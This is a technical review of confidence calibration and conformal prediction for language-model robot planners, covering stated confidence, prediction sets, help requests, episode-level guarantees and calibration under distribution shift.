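Asking the model for a confidence score takes only one call. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models and found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were correct.

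Overconfidence of this kind need not make the robot ask any extra questions. If a model states 95% confidence when it is right 80% of the time, and 90% when it is right 60% of the time, its scores are still in the correct order and the threshold adjusts to compensate. Extra questions come from scores that are tied or in the wrong order, and Michael and colleagues found signs of both. They asked models to guess a person's age at death and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years, which can be checked against life tables. The six models without a reasoning mode gave round numbers 91% of the time, which makes ties likely. Their overconfidence also rose by an average of 0.73 points for each point of added difficulty. A value of 1 would mean roughly that stated confidence does not change with difficulty, and one small model, Claude Haiku 3, reached 0.996.

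The five reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better. They gave round numbers 61% of the time, and their overconfidence rose by only 0.17 points per point of difficulty. All 11 models are from 2025 or earlier. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still treats overconfidence as a problem in reasoning models, because their stated values cluster in a narrow range. It uses additional training before reinforcement learning to spread these values out, which improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

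Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity carries better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a simple linear readout of a model's internal activity gave a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy, but the model's stated confidence followed an almost unrelated direction in that activity. Using that estimate requires access to the model's internals, which a designer with only a text interface doesn't have.

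Reasoning also complicates the letter probability, because a model that has just argued for option B will tend to answer B with near certainty. The probability then reflects only one of the lines of argument the model might have written. *CommCP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless uses this score for household robots that share what they have seen. The model first writes an analysis of whether an object is relevant to another robot's search. In a second call, it answers with a single letter, and the probability of that letter is the score.

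The one direct measurement here is evidence against the worry that reasoning first pushes a model's probabilities toward 1. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) had a vision-language model rate the outputs of other models. Asking it to reason before rating cut the share of ratings with a probability above 0.99 from 51.4% to 25.6%. This result comes from one model with seven billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a large reasoning model would behave the same way.

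Another option is to sample several lines of reasoning and combine their answers. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, 2026) weights each line by a score and calibrates when to withhold the answer. On the same kind of school mathematics problems, a majority vote was right 82.3% of the time and the weighted vote 87.4%. Withholding fewer than 5% of the answers raised accuracy on the rest to 90.1%.

### A judge for instructions translated into logic

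A second model can score the first model's finished output. Yuan and colleagues use a vision-language model to judge the predicted outcomes of a robot's motions. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to instructions that a language model translates into temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as reaching a goal within 20 seconds. The robot's motion planner needs a single formula, so the system accepts or withholds the translation instead of returning a set of candidates.

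One model translates the formula back into English, and another rates how well the result matches the original instruction in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The back-translation score is 1 minus the average rating. A second score is 1 minus the share of five repeated translations that fall in the largest group of logically equivalent formulas. The final score is the average of the two and takes at least seven model calls to compute.

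To set the threshold, the system accepts as many calibration translations as it can while keeping

(number accepted and wrong + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ ε.

With 200 calibration cases and ε = 0.10, the method may accept wrong translations for at most 19 of them. The guarantee is marginal and limits the share of all instructions for which the method accepts a wrong formula.

The main test used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that mistranslated 48% of the instructions into signal temporal logic (STL). At ε = 0.10, with 600 calibration cases:

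| Score | Chance of ranking a wrong translation as worse than a right one | Translations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of five samples | 0.655 | 0% |
| Back-translation | 0.634 | 28.0% |
| Average of both | 0.706 | 34.7% |

With agreement as the score, the system ranked errors slightly better than with back-translation but still accepted no translations. The lowest ε it could meet was 0.27, which by the formula means that 161 of the 600 translations were wrong even though all five samples agreed. These translations all scored 0, so the system had to accept all of them or none. Back-translation has a finer scale and could separate some of them.

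Three ways of asking a model to judge performed almost identically, and averaging them raised the ranking figure only to 0.656, presumably because they made the same mistakes. Even with the combined score, if 34.7% of translations pass and up to 10% of all instructions may lead to accepted errors, as many as 29% of the formulas the robot executes could be wrong. With a more accurate translator, which used a different logic and made errors in about 15% of cases, the same method accepted 88.9% of translations.

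### Training the planner for smaller sets

The designer can also change the model so that its probabilities work better with a threshold. CoFineLLM, by Wang and colleagues, trains the planner with the loss

L = L_CE + λ × average of ψ(p_right) × max(0, p_rival − c), with c = 1 − q̂.

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, which falls as the probability of the right action rises. In the second term, p_right is the probability of the right action, p_rival is the highest probability of any wrong one, and c is the threshold probability an action needs to enter the set. The function ψ is smooth, close to 1 if the right action is in the set and close to 0 if it isn't. The second term therefore penalizes a rival in the set mainly when the right action is there too. As the probabilities change during training, the software periodically recomputes c from 400 calibration missions.

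An earlier loss, designed for image classifiers, penalised large prediction sets whether or not they contained the right action, and had no cross-entropy term. Training this planner with it left the help rate at 100%, because the untrained model was so confident in wrong actions that small changes to its parameters barely changed the loss.

The missions came from BabyAI-Text, the grid simulator behind the CoFineLLM results in the previous section. A fair test of the extra term compares it with ordinary cross-entropy training on the same 4,000 missions:

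| Target coverage | Set size, ordinary | Set size, CoFineLLM | Help rate, ordinary | Help rate, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.037 | 1.010 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.077 | 1.046 | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 1.138 | 1.109 | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 1.159 | 1.154 | 14.4% | 13.3% |

At the 95% target, ordinary training accounts for most of the drop in the help rate from 100%, and the conformal term lowers it by another three points. That reduction is still useful, because the share of missions without any question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Much of the benefit disappears at a 96% target, just above the one used in training.

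### Keeping the score fixed

Training changes the score function, so the finished model needs a new threshold, computed from missions not used in training. Changing any other part of the score function also requires a new threshold. These parts include the prompt and its worked examples, the shuffling of the letters, the sampling temperature (which sets how random the output is), the number of samples, and any judge and its prompt.

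Suppose a team calibrates with 20 samples per decision and finds a threshold that admits any action that appears at least once. To save money, it then cuts the number of samples to ten. A correct action with a probability of 10% was missing from the set 12% of the time with 20 samples, and is missing 35% of the time with ten. Because the threshold was calibrated for 20 samples, coverage can now fall below the target. The robot may not ask any more questions than before, so the team may get no warning. The same failure can occur when a provider updates the model behind an interface, and the robot then needs recalibration. Sampling noise alone does not cause this failure, because the calibration scores contain the same noise when the settings are unchanged.

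## Guarantees for one step and for a whole episode

Sorting three objects or fetching a bottle from a closed fridge takes several decisions, and one wrong decision can ruin the task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the prediction set contains the right action with probability 0.95. If misses at different steps are independent, all ten sets contain the right action with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Over 20 steps, the probability is about 0.36. If misses are dependent, the probability for ten steps can be anywhere from 0.50, when no two misses occur in the same attempt, to 0.95, when misses at all ten steps always occur together.

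The user needs a guarantee for the episode, meaning one whole attempt at the task. The probability that the sets at all T steps contain the right action must be at least 1 − ε.

Ren and colleagues explain why the coverage proof fails if the calibration episodes are cut into steps and pooled, so that 20 episodes of 20 steps give 400 cases. The planner's input at each step includes what happened before, and the robot's own action changes what it will face next, so the steps are neither independent nor exchangeable. For example, a vague instruction may produce bad scores at all 20 steps of an episode, and the 400 scores then contain little more information than 20 would. Even a perfect pooled threshold would control only the average miss rate per step, not the share of episodes that contain a miss.

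### Dividing the failure rate among the steps

The simplest remedy gives every step its own threshold. The threshold for step t comes from the scores at step t in N calibration episodes, with a permitted failure rate of ε/T instead of ε. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

P(a miss at any step) ≤ T × ε/T = ε,

however the steps depend on one another. This is the union bound, or Boole's inequality. Lindemann and colleagues use it to cover a pedestrian's position at every step of a forecast.

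The union bound needs a lot of data, because replacing ε with ε/T raises the minimum number of calibration cases from 1/ε − 1 to T/ε − 1. For 20 steps and ε = 0.05, the minimum is 399 episodes.

It can also make the sets larger than necessary. In the same example, each step has coverage of 0.9975. If misses are independent, the whole episode has coverage of 0.951, so the sets are barely larger than they need to be. If all the misses fall in the same few episodes, the whole episode has coverage of 0.9975, and the robot asks more questions or takes wider detours than it needs to.

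### Scoring an episode by its worst step

KnowNo instead gives each calibration episode a single score, that of its worst step:

s̄ = max over t of s(xₜ, yₜ),

where xₜ is the planner's input at step t and yₜ is the right action. The threshold q̂ comes from these N scores as before. Whole episodes can be independent draws from one distribution even though their steps are not, so the usual proof applies. If the worst step of a new episode scores at most q̂, so does every other step.

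For ε = 0.05 this requires only 19 episodes, whatever their length. That is the minimum for the marginal guarantee, though, and a team that calibrates once will want the calibration-conditional one. Even with the largest score as the threshold, that takes enough episodes for (1 − ε)ᴺ to fall to δ. With the union bound, each step has to meet the same condition at ε/T and δ/T. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the minimum numbers of episodes are:

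| Steps per episode | Union bound, marginal | Union bound, calibration-conditional | Worst step, marginal | Worst step, calibration-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 199 | 1,379 | 19 | 90 |
| 20 | 399 | 3,037 | 19 | 90 |
| 50 | 999 | 8,513 | 19 | 90 |

Worst-step calibration also adjusts to how much misses cluster. If the scores at 20 steps are independent, the threshold has to admit the right action at 99.74% of steps, about the same as under the union bound, but 95% is enough if all 20 steps of an episode share the same score. The threshold still tends to rise with episode length, because the maximum over more steps is usually higher.

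### Keeping late steps from dominating

One threshold for all steps works badly when some steps are always harder than others. Forecast errors usually grow with time. Suppose a forecast that is off by e metres after one step is off by t × e metres after t steps, and e is at most 0.15 in 95% of episodes. The largest error then always comes at the last step, so over ten steps the threshold is about 1.5 m. The robot has to draw a disc of that radius even around the forecast for the next step, where 0.15 m would be enough.

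Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, correct this with a weight for each step:

s̄ = max(w₁e₁, …, w_T e_T), with radius q̂/wₜ at step t,

where eₜ is the forecast error at step t. In the example, weights of 1/t give a threshold of 0.15 and a radius of 0.15t metres, which fits every step.

To find the weights, they split the calibration episodes in two. On the first part, they choose non-negative weights that sum to one and minimize the 1 − ε quantile of the score. Fixing the sum rules out setting every weight to zero, and it doesn't limit the choice of discs because rescaling all the weights together leaves the discs unchanged. They compute q̂ on the second part because the score function must be fixed before calibration. The resulting regions for forecasts of pedestrian paths and of an F-16 jet's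 altitude were much smaller than those from the union bound.

### Using the episode threshold one step at a time

The worst-step threshold defines a set of whole action sequences. With five options and ten steps there are almost ten million sequences, and the robot could not list them in advance anyway, since it sees the input for step 2 only after acting at step 1. Ren and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to:

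max over t of s(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ q̂ ⇔ s(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ q̂ at every t ⇔ yₜ is in the set for step t, at every t.

The robot can therefore apply the same q̂ when it reaches each step, and the stepwise sets together make up exactly the episode's set. This works because the score is a maximum. If it were an average, whether an action belonged in the set at step 2 would depend on steps the robot had not reached.

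A second difficulty is that calibration episodes contain only correct actions. A robot in use makes mistakes, which lead it into situations that calibration never included.

To see why the guarantee still holds, imagine a flawless run of each new task, in which the robot takes the right action at every step. Flawless runs come from the same distribution as the calibration episodes, so with probability at least 1 − ε the sets contain the right action at every step. When the robot attempts the same task under the same conditions, its first input is the same as in the flawless run. Whenever the set contains the right action, the robot executes it, either alone or after asking, so the next input is also the same. The runs can diverge only at a step where the set misses the right action, and a flawless run has such a step with probability at most ε. Such an episode already counts as a failure,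 so the robot's later actions don't affect the guarantee.

After the first miss, the robot has no guarantee. It may recover, or it may make several more mistakes without asking for help, because ε limits only how many episodes contain a miss. The other assumptions behind the task guarantee must also hold at every step. For example, a gripper that succeeds in 98% of its motions completes ten in a row only 82% of the time.

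### When several actions are acceptable

The person may pick any acceptable option in the set when a single-step task has several right answers, but has less freedom when a task takes several steps.

Suppose the robot has to pick up a blue, a yellow and a green block in any order. The acceptable actions at the second step depend on the first, so the acceptable sequences form a tree. Calibration follows one branch of this tree, taking the acceptable option with the highest model score at each step. Ren and colleagues show in their appendix that the sets contain every action on this branch with the guaranteed probability. The proof therefore covers the whole task only if the person picks the acceptable option that the model scored highest, which may not be the top option in the set, since that one could be wrong. Ren and colleagues suggest listing the options in order of score and asking the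 person to take the first acceptable one.

When the robot acts alone, it stays on the branch automatically. The set includes every option whose score meets the threshold, so if it contains any acceptable option, it contains the highest-scoring acceptable one.

A reasonable person can break this rule. Suppose the model scores starting with the blue block slightly higher than starting with the green one, and plans well after blue but poorly after green. Calibration episodes always start with blue. If the robot offers both and the person says green, the next input comes from a branch that was not in the calibration data, and the right action may score below the threshold. The task can then fail even though the person made an acceptable choice. Labeling the calibration episodes with the choices the user would actually make would make calibration follow the user's branch, but the sets would grow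 whenever the user's choice had a low score.

### Sorting food by someone else's taste

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method on a robot arm that sorted toy food. Each trial put three of 28 items on a table, and the robot had to place those that a simulated person liked on a blue plate and the others on a green one. The person mostly liked healthy food, with exceptions such as peaches. The prompt listed only five likes and five dislikes, so the planner had to guess the rest or ask. The target was 0.75, and each method had 50 trials:

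| Method | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help, share of steps | Help, share of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 0.41 | 0.38 | – | 0 | 0 |

KnowNo's task success of 0.74 is one point below the target of 0.75, well within the chance variation of about six points for 50 trials. Meeting that target over three independent steps requires coverage of about 91% at each step.

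The two help rates describe the same behaviour. If the robot asks for help at 58% of steps, and each step is independent of the others, then 1 − 0.42³, or about 93%, of three-step trials include at least one request. So a person could rarely leave this robot alone for a whole trial, even though it took 42% of its steps without help.

Simple Set, which uses the model's probabilities without calibrating them, matched KnowNo's plan success in simulation with a nominal target of only 0.58. With a nominal target of 0.75, it asked for help at 87% of steps.

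### Robot teams and missions in temporal logic

Worst-step calibration extends to teams if every choice by every robot counts as a step. Wang and colleagues do this in their multi-robot planner S-ATLAS, where the robots choose one after another. An episode's score is the worst score over all robots and time steps.

The alternative is to let one language model choose a joint action for the whole team. Each robot has 28 possible actions, so two robots have 28² = 784 joint actions, and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. In a two-robot comparison using Llama 3-8B, a small Meta model, and a 90% target, S-ATLAS asked for help with 8% of its decisions and the joint planner with 30%. S-ATLAS makes two decisions for each joint one, so it could ask for help at up to 16% of time steps, about half the joint planner's 30%.

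Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, shorten the planning problem instead. The user of their system, HERACLEs, describes each subtask in ordinary language and uses linear temporal logic to specify the subtasks' order and conditions. For example, a robot might have to deliver either an apple or a drink before it delivers a pen. A conventional planner uses the logic formula to pick the next subtask, and the language model chooses up to seven actions to carry it out. The threshold still comes from the worst step of the whole mission.

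Both groups assumed that the robots execute every action perfectly, so success here means a correct plan:

| Planner | Language model | Success, 90% target | Help rate | Success, 95% target | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-ATLAS | GPT-3.5 | 94.6% | 4.4% | 96.6% | 8.1% |
| HERACLEs | Llama 2-13B | 93.3% | 9% | 97.2% | 12% |
| HERACLEs | Llama 3-8B | 91.0% | 20% | 98.1% | 24% |

All six success rates are above target, partly because of rounding. S-ATLAS used 30 calibration episodes and a 95% target, so its threshold is the largest of the 30 scores, and the theoretical average coverage is 30/31, or 96.8%. Both groups also drew new calibration episodes for every test mission, which matches the marginal guarantee but not how a deployed robot would be calibrated. If a team calibrated HERACLEs just once, with the same 20 episodes and a 90% target, it would have a 39% chance of coverage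 below 90%.

The low help rates of S-ATLAS are per decision. At a 4.4% help rate, a mission with 30 decisions would include at least one question about 74% of the time, if the chance of a question at each decision doesn't depend on the others.

HERACLEs asked for help far less often than KnowNo, which had help rates of 81% with Llama 2-13B and 67% with Llama 3-8B at the 90% target. The comparison favours HERACLEs, because its user has already written down the logical structure of the mission, while KnowNo received the same mission as English text. To measure how much that structure matters, the researchers ran a smaller test in which the mission was to deliver four objects in any order, and they merged more and more of the deliveries into one subtask. The help rate was 10% with four separate subtasks, 35% with two deliveries merged, 50% with three, and 85% with all four, when the language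 model had to plan the whole mission by itself.

Without help, HERACLEs planned 81.3% of missions correctly with Llama 2-13B and 89.7% with Llama 3-8B. Yet at the 90% target, it asked for help about twice as often with Llama 3-8B, and that help raised its accuracy by only 1.3 points.

The calibration in S-ATLAS does not cover retries. When a robot's set contains several actions, the team can redraw the order in which the robots choose and restart the time step, in the hope of getting single-action sets without asking a person. This worked in two of five demonstration cases. But each retry also gives the planner another chance to produce a single wrong action. Suppose each order independently produces a single right action 55% of the time, a single wrong one 5% of the time, and several options including the right one 40% of the time. A team that asks a person straight away fails at 5% of such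 steps, one that retries once before asking fails at 7%, and one that retries until it gets a single action fails at 8.3%. Wang and colleagues switched retries off when they measured the success rates. HERACLEs raises a similar question, because it looks for another subtask before it asks a person.

### Routes of varying length

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) applies worst-step calibration to agents that follow spoken-style directions, such as "enter the second door", through scanned buildings. At each viewpoint the agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops, so the numbers of steps and available actions vary. The method divides each action's score by 2 − p_max, where p_max is the probability of the agent's most probable action, and then takes the maximum over the route. Like the weights for forecasts, this division keeps hard steps from setting the threshold for easy ones.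 With a threshold of 0.6 and one minus the probability as the score, an action needs a probability of 0.37 to enter the set when p_max is 0.95, but only 0.10 when p_max is 0.5.

They compared this with calibration on pooled steps. For DUET, one of four navigation models they tested, the average share of steps covered in unfamiliar buildings was:

| Target | Pooled steps: coverage | Pooled steps: set size | ENCP: coverage | ENCP: set size |
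|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.854 | 2.6 | 0.965 | 6.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.729 | 1.4 | 0.936 | 6.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.608 | 1.0 | 0.897 | 5.2 |

Feliren and colleagues blame the pooled method's shortfall on the dependence between steps, but the calibration routes came from buildings the models had seen in training, while the test routes came from new buildings. A second score, which is zero for the agent's favourite action, helps separate the two causes. At the 0.70 target, its pooled threshold was zero, which can happen only if the favourite action was right at 70% or more of the calibration steps. In the new buildings it was right at about 62%, so the change of buildings probably explains much of the shortfall.

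The table also shows coverage per step, which is easier to achieve than coverage of a whole route. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes at random from the same pool, average whole-route coverage stayed within 0.0017 of the target. When they moved from familiar to unfamiliar buildings, this average exceeded the target in only one of six combinations of model and dataset.

In a final experiment, the simulator supplied the right action whenever DUET's set was too large. DUET reached its destination on 71.2% of routes without help. Asking for help only when the set had more than eight actions raised this to 91.1%, with a question rate of 32.3%. Asking whenever the set had more than one action raised it to 98.8%, with a question rate of 68.7%.

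Feliren and colleagues note that their guarantee does not cover these assisted routes, since help changes what the agent sees next. KnowNo avoids this problem because its calibration episodes contain only right actions, so a correct answer keeps the robot on the kind of episode it was calibrated for. ENCP is calibrated on routes the agent takes by itself, including wrong turns, and a correct answer leads the agent away from those routes. If ENCP were calibrated on correct routes instead, and the agent asked for help whenever its prediction set contained more than one action, KnowNo's proof would also apply to the assisted routes, at least in buildings like those used for calibration.

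## Which tasks and scenes the robot is calibrated on

Every guarantee so far assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. For a home robot, this distribution describes how often each combination of room, objects, user, wording and goal occurs. Calibration only requires sampling tasks from the distribution, so nobody has to specify the probabilities. A team could collect a sample by recording every request in a home for a month and asking the person each time what they meant.

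Ren and colleagues imagine users of future robots stating their true intentions while the robot collects its calibration data. For their own experiments, they wrote programs that generate tasks.

### Tasks from templates

For the simulated table, a program fills a template with a verb, a number or colour, an object and a position, with every combination equally likely. The program makes the instruction ambiguous by swapping in a vaguer word, such as "navy" for "blue" or "near" for "to the left of". Each kitchen scene has three objects, mostly from a list of 18 groceries, sponges and bowls. The kitchen instructions come equally often from seven types, and GPT-4 wrote some of the instructions. Each calibration set is a random sample of 400 tasks. Labelling a set took 1.5 hours for single-step tasks, or about 14 seconds per task, and 4 hours for multi-step tasks, or about 36 seconds per task.

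The test tasks came from the same programs as the calibration tasks, so the premise that both share a distribution held by construction. The resulting success and help rates apply to those programs. For a two-armed robot, Ren and colleagues made every instruction ambiguous, and the robot asked for help with 92% of tasks. They also left out some scenes that a real home would contain. In the food-sorting experiment, the object detector confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so they never put such items on the table together.

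*AmbiK* (2025), which introduces a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, suggests that KnowNo scored well because its test tasks were simple and uniform. All the methods tested on the new dataset did much worse, although the metrics aren't directly comparable with KnowNo's. A robot recalibrated on the harder tasks should keep its coverage but ask more questions.

### Which way the error goes

Coverage falls below the target if the right actions tend to have higher nonconformity scores than in calibration, which happens when the new tasks are harder for the planner. If their scores tend to be lower, coverage exceeds the target and the robot asks questions that a new threshold would avoid. If the scores keep the same distribution, coverage doesn't change, even if the kitchen looks very different.

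If a team calibrates a robot in one home and moves it to another, exchangeability no longer holds. Coverage will probably fall if the second home is full of unfamiliar objects, or rise if it is tidier. Calibrating on many homes restores exchangeability only for a home drawn at random from the same population. Even then, the robot could fail at every task in 5% of homes and still have 95% coverage on average. Tasks in the same home resemble one another, so 400 tasks from four homes contain much less information than one task from each of 400 homes.

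A user who phrases everything unusually also breaks exchangeability if the calibration tasks came from other people. Coverage will usually fall, and the robot may not detect the drop. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates instructions into linear temporal logic and asks the user for help when two language models can't determine the next symbol. One of its instructions tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while" making a delivery. This could mean that the delivery can start at any time, or only after the robot reaches the street. The calibration labels follow the first reading, so the system may confidently produce the wrong formula for a user who means the second.

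Changing the prompt or updating the model changes the score function, so the old calibration scores are no longer exchangeable with new ones, and the error rate can rise or fall. Recalibrating may also require new labels, as in KnowNo, where the labels refer to options that the old model wrote. Labels for a fixed list of actions remain valid.

Tasks can also drift over time, for example if a user gives shorter instructions as they get used to the robot. Exchangeability then fails because later tasks differ systematically from earlier ones. Coverage declines if the short instructions are harder to interpret, and rises if the user learns which phrases work. Clusters of similar tasks are less of a problem. If the robot gets several breakfast requests in a row, each can still have the promised coverage on average over mornings, but failures will tend to occur close together.

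The error is easiest to predict when labellers choose tasks that are easy to label. They skip the vague ones, so the calibration scores are too low, which makes the threshold too low. Suppose 10% of tasks are vague, the calibration set contains none of them, and ε = 0.10. The threshold covers 90% of the clear tasks. If it covers only 40% of the vague ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

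### Planners tested on unfamiliar tasks

The translator's test on unfamiliar tasks shows how large the loss can be. Its calibration tasks were deliveries and transport jobs. The unfamiliar tasks involved relaying messages, interacting with people and exploring. GPT-4o was the main model, and each figure comes from ten rounds of 20 test tasks, with 200 calibration tasks in each round:

| Target | Success, familiar tasks | Success, unfamiliar tasks | Tasks with a question, familiar | Tasks with a question, unfamiliar |
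|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 79.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 80.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 84.5% | 4% | 6% |

At the 99% target, which permits failure on 1% of tasks, the system failed on 15.5% of unfamiliar tasks but asked for help on only 6%. Users would hardly have noticed the drop in reliability from how often it asked. Both datasets have the same proportions of easy, medium and hard tasks, classified by the number of basic statements in the formula, so longer formulas don't explain the drop. Most errors occurred because the right symbol was missing from the prediction set of one or both models.

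In the CoFineLLM experiments, coverage stayed above the target after a milder change. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner on a grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors, then tested it on 80 missions in a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. The four mission types stayed the same. At a 95% target, coverage was 98.1% with their training method and 95.1% with ordinary training. Both had been 98.7% on the original grid, so the ordinary model lost 3.6 points and met the target only because it started well above it. The smaller grid probably also made the missions shorter and therefore easier.

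Coverage also fell only slightly in a text-only test with no robot. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applied settings calibrated on a question-answering dataset to Wikipedia text. Coverage fell from 89.7% to 88.4%, and recalibration raised it to 90.1% with smaller sets. These tests suggest that new objects matter less than new kinds of task, but three experiments are too few to establish a rule.

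### Weak groups behind a good average

Because the guarantee is only an average, the success rate a user sees depends on their mix of tasks. If 90% of tasks are easy and the robot succeeds at all of them, while 10% are hard and it succeeds at half, its overall rate is 95%. A user who gives it mostly hard tasks will see a rate closer to 50%. If the share of hard tasks rises to 30%, the overall rate falls to 85%, even though the robot is no worse at either kind.

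In KnowNo's kitchen tasks, dangerous instructions are one of seven equally common types, so they make up 14.3% of tasks. The guarantee permits an average failure rate of 15% across all tasks, so a robot could fail on every dangerous instruction and still meet it. The observed plan success rate of 0.87 is compatible with failing on nine-tenths of the dangerous instructions and none of the others, though this is a hypothetical worst case, not a reported result.

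Separate thresholds for each type would prevent this, at a price in data. For a target of 0.85 and δ = 0.01, the calibration-conditional rule gives:

| Calibration | Labelled tasks | Threshold | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types together | 400 | 357th of 400 scores | 0.890 |
| Each type separately, same effort | 7 × 57 | 55th of 57 scores | 0.948 |
| Each type separately, full size | 7 × 400 | 357th of 400 scores | 0.890 |

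With the same labelling effort, the robot has to aim for about 95% coverage on average, so it asks more questions. Keeping average coverage at 89% takes 2,800 labelled tasks, or 10.5 hours of labelling at the single-step pace. Even then, the robot applies the wrong threshold if it mistakes a dangerous instruction for a harmless one.

### Fresh data, weights and wider margins

The most direct way to correct for a shift is to collect new calibration tasks where the robot works. This assumes that the coming weeks will resemble the weeks of data collection. A household that makes ten requests a day needs 40 days to supply 400 tasks, and its habits may change in that time. The calibration set also needs the right answers for tasks on which the robot acted without asking for help. If the robot records only the answers to its questions, the set will contain only tasks it was unsure about.

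The whole-task calibration of Liu and colleagues is harder to repeat where the robot works, because each task has to restart from the same position for every candidate threshold. That is practical in a simulator but not in someone's kitchen. But they prove that the robot can keep learning after calibration, by adding expert corrections to its memory, and still keep their limit on task failures.

If the team knows how the mix of tasks has changed, it can reweight the old data. Each calibration case gets a weight wᵢ, equal to how common such cases are now divided by how common they were in calibration. The threshold is the smallest q for which

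sum of wᵢ over cases with sᵢ ≤ q ≥ (1 − ε) × (sum of all wᵢ + w_new),

where w_new is the weight of the new case. With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary rule.

Suppose 360 of 400 calibration tasks were clear and 40 were vague, but half of the new tasks are vague. Each clear task then has a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each vague one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The threshold depends heavily on the 40 vague tasks, and the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², falls from 400 to 144. Reweighting also assumes that the new vague tasks are of the same sort as those in the calibration set. It can't help with types of task that the set doesn't contain, such as the translator's unfamiliar tasks, because there are no examples to reweight.

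A third repair protects against every shift up to a chosen size. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, describe two ways to measure that size. One allows a share r of the probability to move to any other scores. Coverage can then fall by at most r, so the team aims higher by that amount and uses the k-th smallest score, with

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε + r)⌉.

For N = 400, ε = 0.15 and r = 0.05, the threshold is the 361st smallest score instead of the 341st. The other assumption allows every score to move by at most r, and adding r to the threshold corrects for this. If the scores are forecast errors in metres, the radius of every disc grows by r metres.

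The first version is useful only if r is smaller than ε, which is 0.05 for a 95% target. On unfamiliar tasks, the translator's success rate at that target fell by about 15 points, so r would need to be at least about 0.15. The formula would then require more than N scores, and the threshold would be infinite. Robust calibration, which *ConformalNL2LTL* suggests as future work, could therefore meet a 95% target under this shift only by including every possible answer in the set.

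Adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the threshold as errors occur, needs no bound on the shift. But Rahaman and colleagues point out that it guarantees coverage only on average over time. A robot could be reliable for nine days and unreliable on the tenth, and still meet a 90% average.

### Synthetic errors for a changed environment

Rahaman and colleagues combine a safety margin with fresh data from a generative model. They assume the robot can measure a quantity that reflects how the environment has changed, such as traffic density or visibility. Before deployment, they train a diffusion model on forecast errors from several environments. A diffusion model produces samples by removing noise step by step. This one, the "generative prior" of the paper's subtitle, takes the measured quantity as an input and learns which errors go with which conditions.

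In use, the robot first observes its surroundings for a short time to measure the quantity. The model then generates calibration errors for those conditions. Generating whole paths for the other vehicles or pedestrians would also work but takes longer. Each synthetic episode gets a score, which is its largest error over all time steps, forecast lengths and moving obstacles, after dividing each error by a scale σ for its step and obstacle. The threshold q̂ comes from these scores, and the robot keeps clear of discs with radius

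σ × (q̂ + r),

where r is the margin for differences between synthetic and real scores. The robot plans with model predictive control. If no score has to move by more than r to turn the synthetic distribution into the real one, and the planning problem has a solution at every step, the robot stays safe for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − ε. The guarantee is marginal.

They tested this in a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, one of them approaching in the robot's lane. Ten test environments differed from the original calibration data in the obstacles' speeds and sideways goals. The measured quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed. The diffusion model trained on five environments, and the other five were new to it. The target was 90%, and the researchers compared four ways of setting the threshold:

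| Source of calibration errors | Margin r | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | None | Frequent safety violations when the robot planned only once |
| Diffusion model | None | Some violations |
| Diffusion model | Estimated from test data | Near-perfect safety, coverage target met in all ten environments |
| Diffusion model | Calculated from the model's error | Near-perfect safety, coverage target met in all ten environments |

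Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate alone doesn't show that the discs were valid. Synthetic data alone was not enough, since violations occurred when no margin was used.

The guarantee therefore depends on r, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge of the shift. They estimate it from a few trajectories in the new environment or, if there are none, from the most similar environments already seen. This approach suits four of the five new environments, which lay between two training environments. It would work less well for a change that the measured quantity does not reflect. For example, if the obstacles began to brake abruptly without moving sideways, the model would still generate errors for normal braking.

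Another problem is that the proof doesn't support the calculated margin, even though the margin worked in the simulation. The formula for the discs needs a bound on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the largest distance any score has to move. The calculation instead bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, a root-mean-square distance that can be much smaller. Suppose every synthetic error is 0.2 m, but one real error in five is 1.2 m. The root-mean-square distance is √(0.2 × 1²), or 0.45 m, which gives discs of 0.65 m and coverage of only 80%. The largest distance is 1 m, which would give discs of 1.2 m and cover every error.

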